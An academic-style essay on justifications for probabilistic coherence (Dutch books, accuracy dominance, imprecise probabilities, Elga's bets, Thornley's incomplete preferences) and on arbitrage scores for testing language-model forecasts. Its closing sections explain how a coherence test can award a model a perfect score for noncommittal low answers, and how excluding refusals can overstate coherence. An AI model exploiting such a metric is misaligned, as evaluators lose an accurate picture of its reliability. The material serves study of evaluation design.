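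An opponent can also take a sure profit from two people who disagree. Christensen gave the example of a married couple with different views about the weather, and concluded that such losses don't show that either person is irrational. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, disputes the sharp distinction between such a couple and a single incoherent person. He compares both to a computer system whose processors report conflicting values and have no reliable way to settle which is right. On this view, an ideal reasoner would have to avoid both incoherence and disagreement with others. That is a much stricter standard than coherence within one mind, and Miller accepts that humans can't be expected to meet it.

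The Dutch book argument also depends on coherent people being able to avoid the loss. Hájek points out that everyone who breaks the rules of probability will eventually die, but this is no reason to obey them, because everyone who obeys them will die too. The argument therefore needs the converse theorem, that coherent prices cannot lead to a sure loss, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955. The theorem covers only finite sets of bets made at one time, so a person who is coherent today can still face a sure loss over several days if they plan to revise their credences in the wrong way.

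Hájek noticed that the argument can be reversed even with the converse theorem in place, and he called the reversed version the Czech book argument. Every bet has two sides, so if the 60/60 bettor sells both tickets instead of buying them, the sure loss of 20 cents becomes a sure gain. No set of bets at coherent prices offers a sure gain. The possibility of a sure gain therefore seems to be as good a reason to be incoherent as the possibility of a sure loss is to be coherent.

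He fixes this by including bets that are better than fair. A person who would buy a ticket at 50 cents should also be willing to buy it at 45. Suppose a coherent person gives each party a 50% chance and is offered both tickets at 45 cents each. This person will buy both, paying 90 cents and collecting $1. So coherent people can have sure gains too, but only incoherent people can suffer sure losses, because every bet a coherent person accepts has an average profit of zero or more by that person's own probabilities.

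This breaks the symmetry, but in practice someone surrounded by generous bookies could still profit from incoherent prices. An arbitrage score rules out such profits by letting a hostile opponent choose the side of every bet.

### Valuing the same thing twice

Many defenders of the argument agree that the sure loss is only a sign of the real problem. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone with incoherent credences "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he considered absurd. Skyrms and Armendt built on this idea, treating the loss as a dramatic illustration of a deeper fault in which the person gives two different values to the same thing.

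Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency". In the tournament example, the person values the same payouts at 30 cents as two tickets and at 40 cents as one. To profit, the opponent only has to buy at the lower price and sell at the higher. The 60/60 bettor has a similar problem, since a ticket on the Democrats seems to be worth 60 cents or 50 cents depending on whether we count its price as part of the bet.

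On this reading, the person's valuations conflict whether or not a bookie ever appears. Armendt doesn't claim that such a person is foolish or to blame. The inconsistency may be minor, and someone might have good reason to live with it if the rewards were large enough.

But this interpretation still depends on the package principle, because the 30 cents comes from adding two prices. A follower of Schick would say that the person never valued the pair at 30 cents.

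It also fits some violations better than others. Suppose someone gives 90% to "it will rain tomorrow or it will not". They have made only one judgment, so it is not obvious what it conflicts with. Armendt answers that a ticket on this claim is equivalent to a gift of $1, so a person who values it at 90 cents has given the same thing two values. Hájek is not sure that this is inconsistency, because a person who doesn't notice that two descriptions are equivalent may have failed to draw a logical conclusion without contradicting themselves.

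Christensen (1996) raises another objection in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*. If the fault lies in how a person values bets, it is a fault in their preferences. But someone who is more confident of rain than of "rain or snow" seems to have made a mistake about the weather, whatever they want. He imagines beings who have beliefs but no preferences. If they had these credences, their beliefs would still be flawed.

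Christensen proposes a weaker link between credences and bets. A credence of two-thirds "sanctions" odds of two to one as fair, even if the person has good reasons not to bet or has no interest in money. He concludes that beliefs are themselves defective if they sanction odds that someone could exploit by reasoning alone. He offers this as intuitive support for coherence and accepts that it isn't conclusive proof.

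Critics think the argument still tacitly depends on preferences. Beliefs might sanction two bets separately without sanctioning them together, so the package principle is still needed. Christensen later responded with an argument about "simple agents", who care only about money and value it linearly. He argued that incoherent beliefs are defective in these agents, and therefore in everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the conclusion about everyone doesn't follow, because the example shows only that the beliefs are defective in combination with a simple agent's preferences.

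### Accuracy instead of money

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) argued that the Dutch book argument is too practical to justify a rule about belief. He proposed instead to show that incoherent credences are less accurate than they need to be. De Finetti had already found the central mathematical result, using squared error to measure accuracy.

Whichever party wins, the 60/60 forecaster's squared error is 0.16 for the winner and 0.36 for the loser, a total of 0.52. Giving each party 50% would have made the total 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.50, whichever party won. So we know before the election that 50/50 will be more accurate than 60/60, a relationship called accuracy dominance.

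We can see why this happens by plotting each pair of probabilities as a point. The two possible results are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between them. A forecast's total squared error is its squared distance from the actual result. The point on the line nearest to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.02. The path from (0.6, 0.6) to that point meets the line at a right angle, so Pythagoras' theorem gives 0.52 = 0.02 + 0.50 for either result. Moving to the nearest point therefore always removes 0.02 of error. With more events, the line becomes a many-sided shape and the angle can be wider than a right angle, which makes the improvement larger than the squared distance moved.

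Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a general version. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the best expected score can do no better than to state their actual credence, and strictly proper if any other answer does worse. For every continuous, strictly proper rule, with the penalties for separate events added together, they showed that:

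- if a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast has a lower penalty in every outcome;
- if a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every outcome.

Like the converse Dutch book theorem, the second part shows that becoming coherent removes the problem. The proof follows the geometry above, but replaces squared distance with a different measure of divergence for each scoring rule.

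The result depends on how we measure accuracy. If we use absolute error, the gap between the forecast and the outcome, the 60/60 forecast has a total error of 0.4 + 0.6, or 1. The 50/50 forecast has the same total, so becoming coherent gains nothing. With three rival candidates, an incoherent forecast can even score better than a coherent one. A forecaster who gives each candidate one-third always has a total error of 4/3, while one who gives each candidate 0% always has a total error of 1, despite claiming that nobody will win an election that somebody must win.

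Predd and colleagues exclude absolute error because it rewards misreporting. If a forecaster's credence is 60%, the expected penalty for reporting 60% is 0.48, but reporting 65% reduces it to 0.47. This is a good reason not to use absolute error in a forecasting contest, but it is less clear that it settles what accuracy is. Under a proper rule, no alternative has a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's own credence. The definition calculates that expectation by weighting an event by p and its negation by 1 − p, so the guarantee covers only coherent credences. Someone who doubts that credences should be coherent could ask why only coherent ones deserve it.

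The accuracy argument relies less on addition than the betting argument does. It adds up the penalties for separate events, which might seem to be another form of the package principle, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes later results that support the same conclusion under much weaker conditions.

A critic could also deny that accuracy is what makes credences good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* notes that such a critic can still accept that credences should obey the rules of probability if accuracy is all that fundamentally matters about them.

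Accuracy dominance doesn't mean the 60/60 forecaster should switch to 50/50. If the evidence strongly favours the Democrats, 80/20 could be a better forecast. Its total squared error would be 0.08 if they won but 1.28 if they lost, so it would not be guaranteed to improve on 60/60.

### A forecaster that never bets

These justifications support different criticisms of a language model that states probabilities and never trades on them.

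If incoherence is bad because it loses money, the criticism applies only when people act on the model's forecasts. Suppose a company fears a bad result from either party. One department asks the model about the Democrats, gets a forecast of 60%, and pays 60 cents for insurance that pays $1 if they win. Another department asks about the Republicans, gets the same forecast, and buys the same insurance against a Republican win. The company has spent $1.20 and will receive $1 whichever party wins.

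If the problem is valuing the same thing in two different ways, the argument applies only to a model that values things. We would need evidence that the model uses its stated probabilities when it makes choices, and the experiments by Pal, Yamin and their colleagues gave mixed results on this. Christensen's version assumes less, since it would apply to a model with beliefs and no preferences. But the stated probabilities would still have to be the model's beliefs.

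The accuracy argument doesn't require the model to have beliefs or preferences. Once the outcomes are known, any list of probabilities has a squared error and a log score, whether a person, a model or a spreadsheet produced it. The logarithmic arbitrage score also measures how much a different list of probabilities would be guaranteed to improve the total log score, so it can be interpreted without an opponent or a market.

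The linear score translates less directly into a gain in accuracy. It is the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, and the accuracy gained by moving there depends on the measure. For the 60/60 forecast, the move reduces total squared error by 0.02 but doesn't change absolute error. Accuracy alone therefore justifies the logarithmic arbitrage score more directly than the linear one, provided that the log score is a good measure of accuracy for the purpose at hand.

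## Must a forecaster have one exact probability?

The Dutch book argument assumes that a person has one fair price for each bet, at which they would either buy or sell. Many philosophers and statisticians think this requires more precision than the evidence can support. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Probabilities of 18%, 54% and 91% that the next object will be toothpaste all seem arbitrary, and a faster computer wouldn't help, because the problem lies in the evidence. A range such as 10% to 80% seems more reasonable, though Elga goes on to argue against such ranges.

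The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) makes the same point with two coins. Suppose you have seen one coin land heads in about 50 of 100 tosses, and you know nothing about the other. With exact probabilities, you would probably give heads 50% for both, which hides how different the evidence is. With ranges, you could give exactly 50% for the first coin and 0% to 100% for the second.

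Defenders of exact probabilities reply that the difference between the two coins appears when new evidence arrives, because one more toss should barely change your opinion of the familiar coin but could change your opinion of the other a lot. This doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the familiar coin. Daniel Ellsberg described a case that is harder to explain, an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite, so no single probability distribution fits both. Someone who gives red a probability of one-third and blue a range from zero to two-thirds could have both preferences by avoiding bets with unknown odds. But some economists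 think people suspect that whoever offers the bet knows more than they do, which is compatible with exact probabilities.

### Buying and selling at different prices

A common way to represent an inexact opinion is as a set of probability distributions that the evidence leaves open, called a set of credences. The Encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. The range for a claim runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any member gives it.

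Suppose the committee trades only when no member expects to lose. Its lower price, the most it will pay for a $1 ticket on the claim, then matches the lowest probability any member gives, and its upper price, the least it will sell one for, matches the highest. If the members' probabilities range from 10% to 80%, the committee will buy a toothpaste ticket for 10 cents or less and sell one for 80 cents or more, but it won't trade at prices in between.

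The statistician Peter Walley set out an influential theory of such prices in a 1991 book. His basic condition is that the forecaster avoids sure loss, meaning that no combination of bets at its stated prices loses money in every outcome. In Dragonevskiy's restatement, a set of ranges avoids sure loss exactly when at least one coherent forecast fits inside all of them.

*Convex Imprecise Previsions* points out that this condition still permits some odd prices. One forecaster might refuse to pay more than 90 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay $1. Another might pay 30 cents for a ticket on rain but only 20 cents for one on "rain or snow". Neither is sure to lose money.

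Walley's stronger condition rules these prices out. He called it coherence, but the name "Walley coherence" distinguishes it from the coherence of single probabilities. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) explains it as requiring that a forecaster's other acceptable bets never imply a higher buying price than the one it stated. The rain forecaster fails because anyone who would pay 30 cents for a ticket on rain should pay at least as much for one that also covers snow. Lower prices are Walley coherent exactly when they are the lowest values given by some set of probability distributions.

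### A claim and its negation at 30 to 60 cents

Suppose a forecaster assigns a claim a probability range of 0.3 to 0.6, and assigns its negation the same range. An opponent who sells the forecaster a ticket on each receives 60 cents and pays out $1. An opponent who buys both tickets pays $1.20 and collects $1. The opponent loses money either way, and no other combination of these tickets can guarantee a profit, because a coherent forecast of 50% for each fits inside both ranges.

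Suppose a tester insists on one number for each, and the forecaster gives the midpoints, 0.45 and 0.45, which add up to only 0.90. The opponent can buy half a ticket on each for a total of 45 cents and collect 50 cents whatever happens, so the linear score is 0.05. The logarithmic score is just over 0.01, enough to fail the Negation check that Paleka and colleagues used. The tester created this contradiction by demanding single numbers.

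The original ranges do have a milder fault, since they aren't Walley coherent. The forecaster says it will pay at most 30 cents for the claim, but it is also willing to sell the negation for 60 cents. That sale has the same results as buying the claim for 40 cents:

| Forecaster's bet | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the negation for $0.60 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 |
| Buy the claim for $0.40 | +$0.60 | −$0.40 |

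The forecaster has therefore already agreed, in effect, to pay 40 cents for the claim. *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008) describes Walley-incoherent prices in general as those where the person should be willing to pay more than they said. The upper price doesn't change, because buying the negation for 30 cents is equivalent to selling the claim for 70 cents, and the forecaster already accepts 60. The ranges for the claim and its negation both tighten to 0.4–0.6.

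Walley called the result of this kind of inference the natural extension. A computer can find it by searching all the coherent forecasts within the stated ranges for the claim's lowest and highest probabilities.

After tightening, both midpoints are 50% and the linear score is zero. Tightening doesn't always solve the problem when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win and a forecaster knows nothing about any of them. A range of 0% to 100% for each is Walley coherent, but the midpoints add up to 150% and have a linear score of 0.167.

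Imprecision could therefore explain some of the incoherence that researchers find in language models. The linear score is the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, so it also measures how much imprecision this explanation would need. If a model's answers are the midpoints of equally wide ranges, those ranges avoid sure loss only if they extend at least that distance on each side.

In the stock experiment by Andrews and Sarkar, GPT-OSS-120B would have needed ranges averaging about 0.2 percentage points on either side, which are easy to excuse as imprecision. Mistral Small 3.2 would have needed about 20 points on either side, which is hard to justify when the model had 60 past returns to estimate the frequencies from.

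### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks probability ranges are irrational even when the evidence is thin. He imagines offering someone two bets, one immediately after the other, on a claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow".

| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

The person knows in advance that they will be offered both bets, cares only about money, and won't change their opinion of H between the bets. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person would accept at least one of the bets, because refusing both means giving up a guaranteed $5.

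Someone with an exact credence in H will always take at least one of the bets, because Bet A is attractive if that credence is below 60% and Bet B is attractive if it is above 40%. But suppose the person's credence is a range from 10% to 80%. Depending on which probability in the range they use, the average profit is anywhere from −$5 to $12.50 on Bet A, and from −$7.50 to $10 on Bet B. Each bet therefore seems optional, so the person may refuse A and then refuse B.

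Each bet is like paying $10 for a ticket that pays $25 if it wins, or 40 cents per dollar of payout. The person's lower prices are 10 cents for H and 20 cents for its negation, so they buy neither ticket. They miss a sure gain but suffer no sure loss, so their prices still satisfy both of Walley's conditions.

Elga considers several rules that would stop the person from refusing both bets, and objects to each:

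- The person could bet as if their credence were the midpoint, 45%. A $100 ticket would then be worth exactly $45 to them. But if the evidence is too thin to support an exact probability, it is strange that it should support an exact price.
- The range could narrow after each choice. Refusing A would leave 60% to 80%, which makes B attractive. But then someone who chose a raincoat over a suede jacket would have to become more confident of rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.
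- The person could plan to accept B after refusing A, or judge the two choices as a sequence. But B has the same payoffs whether or not they were ever offered A. Elga sees no reason for the earlier refusal to matter to someone who cares only about money.

Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend a rule that Elga had wrongly dismissed. Under this rule, a person chooses the option whose worst average result, across all the probabilities in the range, is best. Someone who follows it and thinks ahead will accept both bets. If they take A, they will then take B, because the two together guarantee $5, while A alone has a worst average of −$5. If they refuse A, they will also refuse B, whose worst average is −$7.50, and end up with nothing.

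Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted that his argument does not work against this rule, but noted that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning relevant information.

Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the rule works for any range, provided the person will remember the first choice and expects to follow the rule at the second. If the lowest probability of H is above 40%, Bet B is favourable at every probability in the range, so anyone who has refused A must take B. If the lowest probability is 40% or less, refusing A has a worst average of at most zero, while taking A has a worst average of at least $5, so the rule requires taking A.

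Some more permissive rules allow a person to refuse both bets, and Chandler doubts that Elga has shown this to be irrational. Refusing both is worse than accepting both, but the person never chooses between those two options, because they decide about A first and about B later.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele go further and argue that a rule can legitimately permit someone to refuse both bets. They say Elga's reasoning would also seem to show that no two goods are ever impossible to rank, which is more than most people would accept. Sarah Moss explains people's conflicting intuitions about the problem by comparing it to a moral dilemma. She also found that Elga had judged the midpoint rule too favorably, since someone who follows it may bet in ways that no exact credences would justify. The three candidates with midpoints of 50% each are an example.

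Sahlin and Weirich's defence works for a person who knows that the second bet is coming. A language model that is offered the two bets in separate conversations has no information about the other bet. If it gave H the same exact probability each time, it would accept at least one of the bets without planning. If it gave H a wide range of probabilities, it might refuse both. Exact probabilities therefore have a practical advantage for such a model, even if a range would represent its evidence better.

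### Rewarding an honest range

A strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives a forecaster with an exact credence a reason to report it. Ideally, a similar rule would exist for ranges, so that a forecaster whose evidence supports a 50% to 70% chance of rain would do best by reporting that range. But this forecaster has no single expected score, because each probability in the range gives a different one.

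Suppose a forecaster has a range of probabilities, and a scoring rule must make the expected score of an honest report at least as good as that of any other report under every probability in the range, and better under at least one. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that no such rule exists. If the honest report never has to score better, the only rules that qualify give every report the same score.

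A forecaster who knows nothing about whether it will rain would honestly report "0% to 100%". This range includes certainty of rain and certainty of no rain, so the report must score at least as well as any other whether or not it rains. But a forecaster with an exact credence of 60% must expect to score at least as well by reporting 60% as by reporting "0% to 100%". Both conditions can hold only if the two reports get the same score in each outcome. The same reasoning applies to every other report except exactly 0% or exactly 100%.

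Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane published an earlier impossibility result in 2012. As Singh and colleagues summarise it, a rule for scoring ranges of probabilities must either weaken the incentive to be honest or let more precise forecasts dominate some imprecise ones. Other philosophers later proved similar results, including that such rules can reward false precision.

The philosopher Jason Konek responded by proposing a family of scoring rules based on the Hurwicz criterion, which averages an option's best and worst expected results, weighted by how cautious the forecaster is. Forecasters can use these rules to compare reports, but Singh and colleagues' results imply that the rules still don't make an honest range strictly better than every alternative.

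In their own solution, the person who will use the forecast pays the forecaster a share of what the resulting decision earns. This decision-maker turns a range into a decision by some method, such as averaging the probabilities or preparing for the worst. If the forecaster knows the method, other reports can earn it as much as an honest range. With averaging, for example, "50% to 70%" and "60%" lead to the same decision and the same pay. The decision-maker therefore picks the method at random after receiving the report, and tells the forecaster in advance only how likely each method is.

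For example, suppose the decision-maker uses a weighted average of the two ends of the range, with every weighting equally likely. The forecaster's pay falls as the squared error of the resulting probability rises. If the forecaster's actual range is 50% to 70%, reporting exactly 60% instead of that range raises its expected squared error by about 0.003 on average. It does best by reporting both ends correctly, because the decision-maker might rely on either one.

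This depends on the forecaster using the decision-maker's weighting to judge its own prospects. A forecaster with its own attitude to uncertainty might not. The payment also depends on the outcome, so this method can't replace an arbitrage score for events that are years away.

### Charging only for unavoidable loss

A small change to the linear program that Andrews proposed for single probabilities gives an arbitrage score for ranges. The opponent must now pay the upper price to buy a ticket and accept the lower price to sell one, with the same limit on the total stake. If event i has a lower price of lᵢ and an upper price of uᵢ, the most the opponent can guarantee is

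range score = min over coherent q of [ max over i of max(lᵢ − qᵢ, qᵢ − uᵢ, 0) ]

This is the smallest amount by which we could extend every range in both directions to make room for a coherent forecast. When the lower and upper prices are equal, it is the ordinary linear score. Here are some results for a claim and its negation, with the same range for each:

| Range for each | Linear score of midpoints | Range score | Width |
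|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 60% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 55% to 65% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 30% to 60% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 40% to 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0% to 100% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Exactly 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster that gives ranges can still lose money for certain, as it does if its range is 55% to 65% for both sides and it pays 55 cents for each ticket. The 30% to 60% forecaster is no longer penalised. A tester who also wanted to measure Walley incoherence could report how far that forecaster's ranges tighten, which is 0.10 here.

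A forecaster can get a perfect range score by answering "0% to 100%" to everything. Widening a range never raises the score, because it only gives the opponent worse prices. A useful test must therefore also reward informative answers.

If the test simply penalised wide ranges, a forecaster would score best by giving any coherent set of exact probabilities, such as 50% for the claim and 50% for its negation, whether or not the evidence supported them. To discourage false precision, the test has to compare at least some forecasts with what happened. The impossibility results mean that no fixed scoring rule can make an honest range the best report according to every probability in it, so the tester also has to decide how much credit to give a forecast for being informative.

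The width of a probability range isn't a reliable measure of ignorance either. Suppose a friend knows whether some claim is true, while you have no idea, so your range for it is 0% to 100%. The friend paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes the correct answer ("true" or "false") on the heads side and the other answer on the tails side. Before the toss, you give heads exactly 50%. The coin then lands with "true" facing up. It has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it isn't, so your range for heads also becomes 0% to 100%. Learning something has widened your range, which philosophers call dilation.

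Very wide ranges can also prevent learning. If a forecaster starts with a range of 0% to 100% and updates every distribution in its set in the usual way, the range stays at 0% to 100% after ordinary evidence. This happens because some of the starting probabilities are so extreme that they remain close to 0 or 1 whatever the evidence. The Encyclopedia calls this belief inertia. One proposed remedy is never to start with the full range.

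### Language models that give ranges

Mixing a probability distribution with complete ignorance, as *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) describes, is an easy way to turn coherent single probabilities into Walley-coherent ranges. With a 20% share of ignorance, a probability of 60% becomes a range of 48% to 68%. But every uncertain event gets a range of the same width, so the ranges can't show that a model has better information about one subject than another. The method also requires coherent probabilities to start with, which language models often don't produce.

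Another approach is to compare several versions of a model. Dragonevskiy writes that Manchingal and colleagues did this in their 2026 work on "Credal LLMs", deriving ranges after training from a group of adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model. Other researchers have trained classifiers to produce ranges directly. Dragonevskiy points out that none of these methods guarantees that the ranges avoid sure loss, or has a mechanism to stop them from collapsing to single numbers during training.

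Dragonevskiy proposes training a language model to state a lower and an upper price for each claim. A reward for accurate and informative answers would narrow the ranges between these prices. One group of opponents would look for logical contradictions and profit whenever no coherent forecast fit within the ranges. Another group, called calibration bettors, would bet on questions with known answers and profit when the model was more precise than its record justified.

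Dragonevskiy conjectures that these pressures would balance when the width of each range matched the model's actual uncertainty. In a simple case with many similar events, the range should match a credible interval, which contains the unknown frequency with a chosen probability. For example, if all frequencies were equally plausible at first and 7 of 10 such events then happened, a 95% interval would run from about 39% to 89%. If 70 of 100 happened, it would narrow to about 60% to 78%.

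Nobody has yet shown that training works this way. Dragonevskiy's experiments used single probabilities, and he lists ranges among the problems still open after the first three training experiments. Those experiments suggest that the calibration bettors, or something like them, would be necessary. The first one trained a model on facts and penalised contradictions but lacked the later truth term, and one form of collapse was to answer 50% to everything. A model that could state ranges could avoid the penalty even more easily.

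## What if the forecaster declines to bet?

Suppose someone gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each, and an opponent offers them the losing pair of election tickets. They might add up the prices, see the sure loss and decline, or they might never gamble at all. Either way, they keep their incoherent credences and lose nothing, so it is unclear how a Dutch book counts against them.

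### Replies to the refusal objection

One reply draws on Ramsey's view that everyday actions, such as walking to the station, are already bets. This applies even to someone who avoids casinos. But circumstances set the odds on everyday choices, and only certain combinations of those choices produce a sure loss, so the 60/60 person might go for years without facing one.

A system that only issues forecasts makes even fewer choices of this kind, because its users are the ones who act on them. Yamin and colleagues had to give their models a decision to make before they could compare the models' probabilities with their actions. Ramsey's reply therefore applies to a forecasting system only through its users. A user who sees both forecasts can notice that they add up to 120% and ignore them, but a user who asked about only one party can't see the inconsistency.

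Another reply is that the bets are hypothetical, so it doesn't matter whether the forecaster would agree to trade. Andrews and Sarkar take this view, noting that nobody can trade on the forecasts they study and treating the "profits" as a measure of incoherence, not as money. This suits a forecasting system well, but a hypothetical loss harms nobody, so we still need another reason to care about incoherence, such as accuracy. The reply also assumes that the forecaster has stated a probability, because without one there is no price for even a hypothetical bet.

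Other defenders, including Skyrms, say the real fault is in how the person values the bets. Skyrms once went further and suggested that anyone open to a Dutch book must be logically confused. Rabinowicz finds this unconvincing because, as Schick argued, the value of several things together need not equal the sum of their separate values. For example, if you could have only one piece of cutlery, you would pick a knife, but once you have a knife, a fork is worth more to you than a second knife.

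This defence doesn't help a system that only issues forecasts. Its answers are probabilities, not the values it places on tickets, and the probabilities of two outcomes must sum to 100% if exactly one of them will happen. So forecasts of 60% for each party in a two-party election are faulty, whether or not a confused mind produced them.

### Is it enough to see the loss coming?

The person who added up the prices escaped in the way Rabinowicz describes, by considering both tickets together instead of one at a time.

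Some Dutch books consist of a single bet, so there are no separate bets to consider together. One example is the bet against a person who gives 90% to "it will rain tomorrow or it will not". But the person would accept that bet only if they didn't notice that they were certain to lose, or didn't mind losing.

When bets come at different times, seeing them coming is not enough. Rabinowicz borrows an example from Christensen. Suppose you suspect that by tomorrow you will have become too doubtful about some claim. You think there is a 20% chance that your credence in it will fall to 50% or lower, and that if this happens, the claim will still have a 75% chance of being true. A bookie makes you these offers:

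- Today, you can pay $1 for a ticket that pays $5 if your credence falls that far.
- Today, you can pay $15 for a ticket that pays $20 if the claim is true. You get a refund if your credence doesn't fall.
- Tomorrow, if your credence has fallen, the bookie will pay you $10 for a ticket that pays $20 if the claim is true.

You will consider each offer at least fair when it comes. If your credence doesn't fall, you lose $1 on the first ticket. If it does fall, you gain $4 on the first ticket but lose $5 by selling for $10 the same bet that you bought for $15, so you still lose $1 overall.

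The obvious defence is to refuse today's tickets, so that the bookie has no reason to come back. Skyrms answered with a bookie who returns tomorrow whatever you do today, and who adds a small bonus, say 10 cents, for every bet you accept. Refusing today no longer prevents tomorrow's sale, which you already expect to be a bad deal. If you refuse today's tickets, you expect to lose 98 cents, whereas accepting them guarantees a loss of 70 or 80 cents. Accepting is the better choice, so you take the bets knowing that you will lose money.

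You could avoid the loss by deciding on all three offers today and sticking to that decision. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that this option doesn't exist, because today you can only predict what you will do tomorrow. If he is right, you never turn down a better option, and the lost dollar is more like a tax on your credences than proof that they are irrational. Rabinowicz replied that we can change the example so that you can commit today but still decide on each offer separately. Levi answered that ignoring an available option is irrational, in which case the fault lies in how you decide and not in your credences. Rabinowicz thinks this standard is too demanding, since nobody considers every combination of choices open to them.

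Levi's demand is even harder to apply to a language model that answers each question in a separate conversation. Such a model can't pick out a losing set of bets and refuse it, so its only safe policy would be to refuse every bet.

A forecaster who refuses every bet can also miss a sure gain. Elga's two bets together guarantee a profit of $5, and a person who thinks ahead and follows Sahlin and Weirich's cautious rule will take both when the offers come one after the other. Rabinowicz adds that the same person will refuse both if the offers come at the same time and the person judges each bet separately, because each looks bad on its own.

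### Thornley on incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a related claim about preferences. Writers on AI safety have often argued that advanced AI agents will maximise expected utility, because agents that don't will end up with something worse than they could have had. Thornley replies that this doesn't follow if an agent's preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one option nor is exactly indifferent between them.

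His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who was exactly indifferent between them would choose the egg if it came with an extra dollar. If the dollar makes no difference, they have a gap in their preferences.

Such a gap seems to allow exploitation. A person who has the egg might swap it for the album, then give up the album and a dollar to get the egg back. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up a dollar poorer. Thornley suggests preventing this with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. A person who has given up the egg must then keep the album, because having the egg and a dollar less is worse than having kept the egg.

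He argues that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows which trades are coming, thinks ahead, and has transitive strict preferences (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z). The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only if every remaining option were worse than something it had turned down, and an agent that thinks ahead would have avoided that situation.

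The best reply is that past offers shouldn't matter. The choice between the album and the cheaper egg is the same whether or not the person once owned the egg. Elga made a similar objection about bets, and Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that rational preferences must be complete and that sticking to a plan is not a satisfactory way to avoid being money-pumped. The objection has some force as a claim about rationality, since nothing in the person's preferences favours the album at the second step. But Thornley is asking how AI agents will behave, and a designer could build in Thornley's policy without settling whether it is rational.

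Real models may well have such gaps. Andrews cites tests by Tak and colleagues (2026) that found widespread violations of the standard axioms of expected utility, which include completeness. Models that used more reasoning did better.

Thornley's argument applies only partly to beliefs. The counterpart of a gap is a range of probabilities within which a forecaster may refuse both to buy and to sell. His policy would help in Elga's example. A person who had refused the first bet would take the second, because ending up with nothing is worse than the sure $5 they had passed up.

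But the policy doesn't protect the 60/60 forecaster, whose exact prices leave no gap. If a ticket on each party costs 59 cents, refusing either one goes against this forecaster's preferences, because it values each at 60 cents. Thornley accepts that Dutch book arguments constrain credences and denies only that they constrain preferences. His policy also requires a memory of past offers, which a model lacks when each question comes in a new conversation.

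### What tests do when a model won't answer

Language models sometimes decline to give a probability, and researchers must then decide what to record. Andrews and Sarkar accepted only correctly formatted answers containing a number from 0 to 1. If a model refused or an error occurred, they asked again.

Retrying probably made little difference to the main results. For GPT-OSS-120B, only 4,114 of 345,500 requests needed a retry, and rate limits caused more than half of the retries. However, the log doesn't count refusals separately and covers only that model. Retrying could matter more on sensitive subjects, where the score might describe a model's answers under pressure rather than its usual behaviour.

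Dragonevskiy excluded a group of questions if the permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no", received less than half of the model's total probability. Otherwise, he rescaled the probabilities of the permitted answers to add up to 1. If a model gave 33% to "yes", 22% to "no" and 45% to other words, it would count as giving the claim 60%. The filter removed 27% of the groups for SmolLM3-3B, so its low median profit of 0.019 describes only the remaining groups. If the model was less coherent on the excluded groups, the median makes it look more coherent than it is.

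Excluding unanswered questions is also likely to remove those on which the model would have stated low confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer questions and state their confidence, then decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted whether they would give an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

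### A perfect score for committing to nothing

Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, show how a test can reward a model for avoiding commitment. They gave four small models 204 logic puzzles. Each has some premises and a claim that the premises prove, disprove or leave open. They asked whether the premises prove the claim and, separately, whether they prove its negation, then measured the probability each model gave to "yes". If these probabilities are p and q, the penalty for incoherence is

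penalty = max(0, p + q − 1)

A model can get a perfect score on every puzzle by giving both questions the same probability of 50% or lower. Mohammad and Hasan therefore also report the sum of the two probabilities, p + q, as a "commitment score". They count a puzzle as decided if one probability is at least 60% and at least 10 percentage points above the other.

| Model | Average penalty | Average total | Puzzles decided | Correct when decided |
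|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.025 | 0.115 | 7% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.166 | 0.674 | 31% | 51% |
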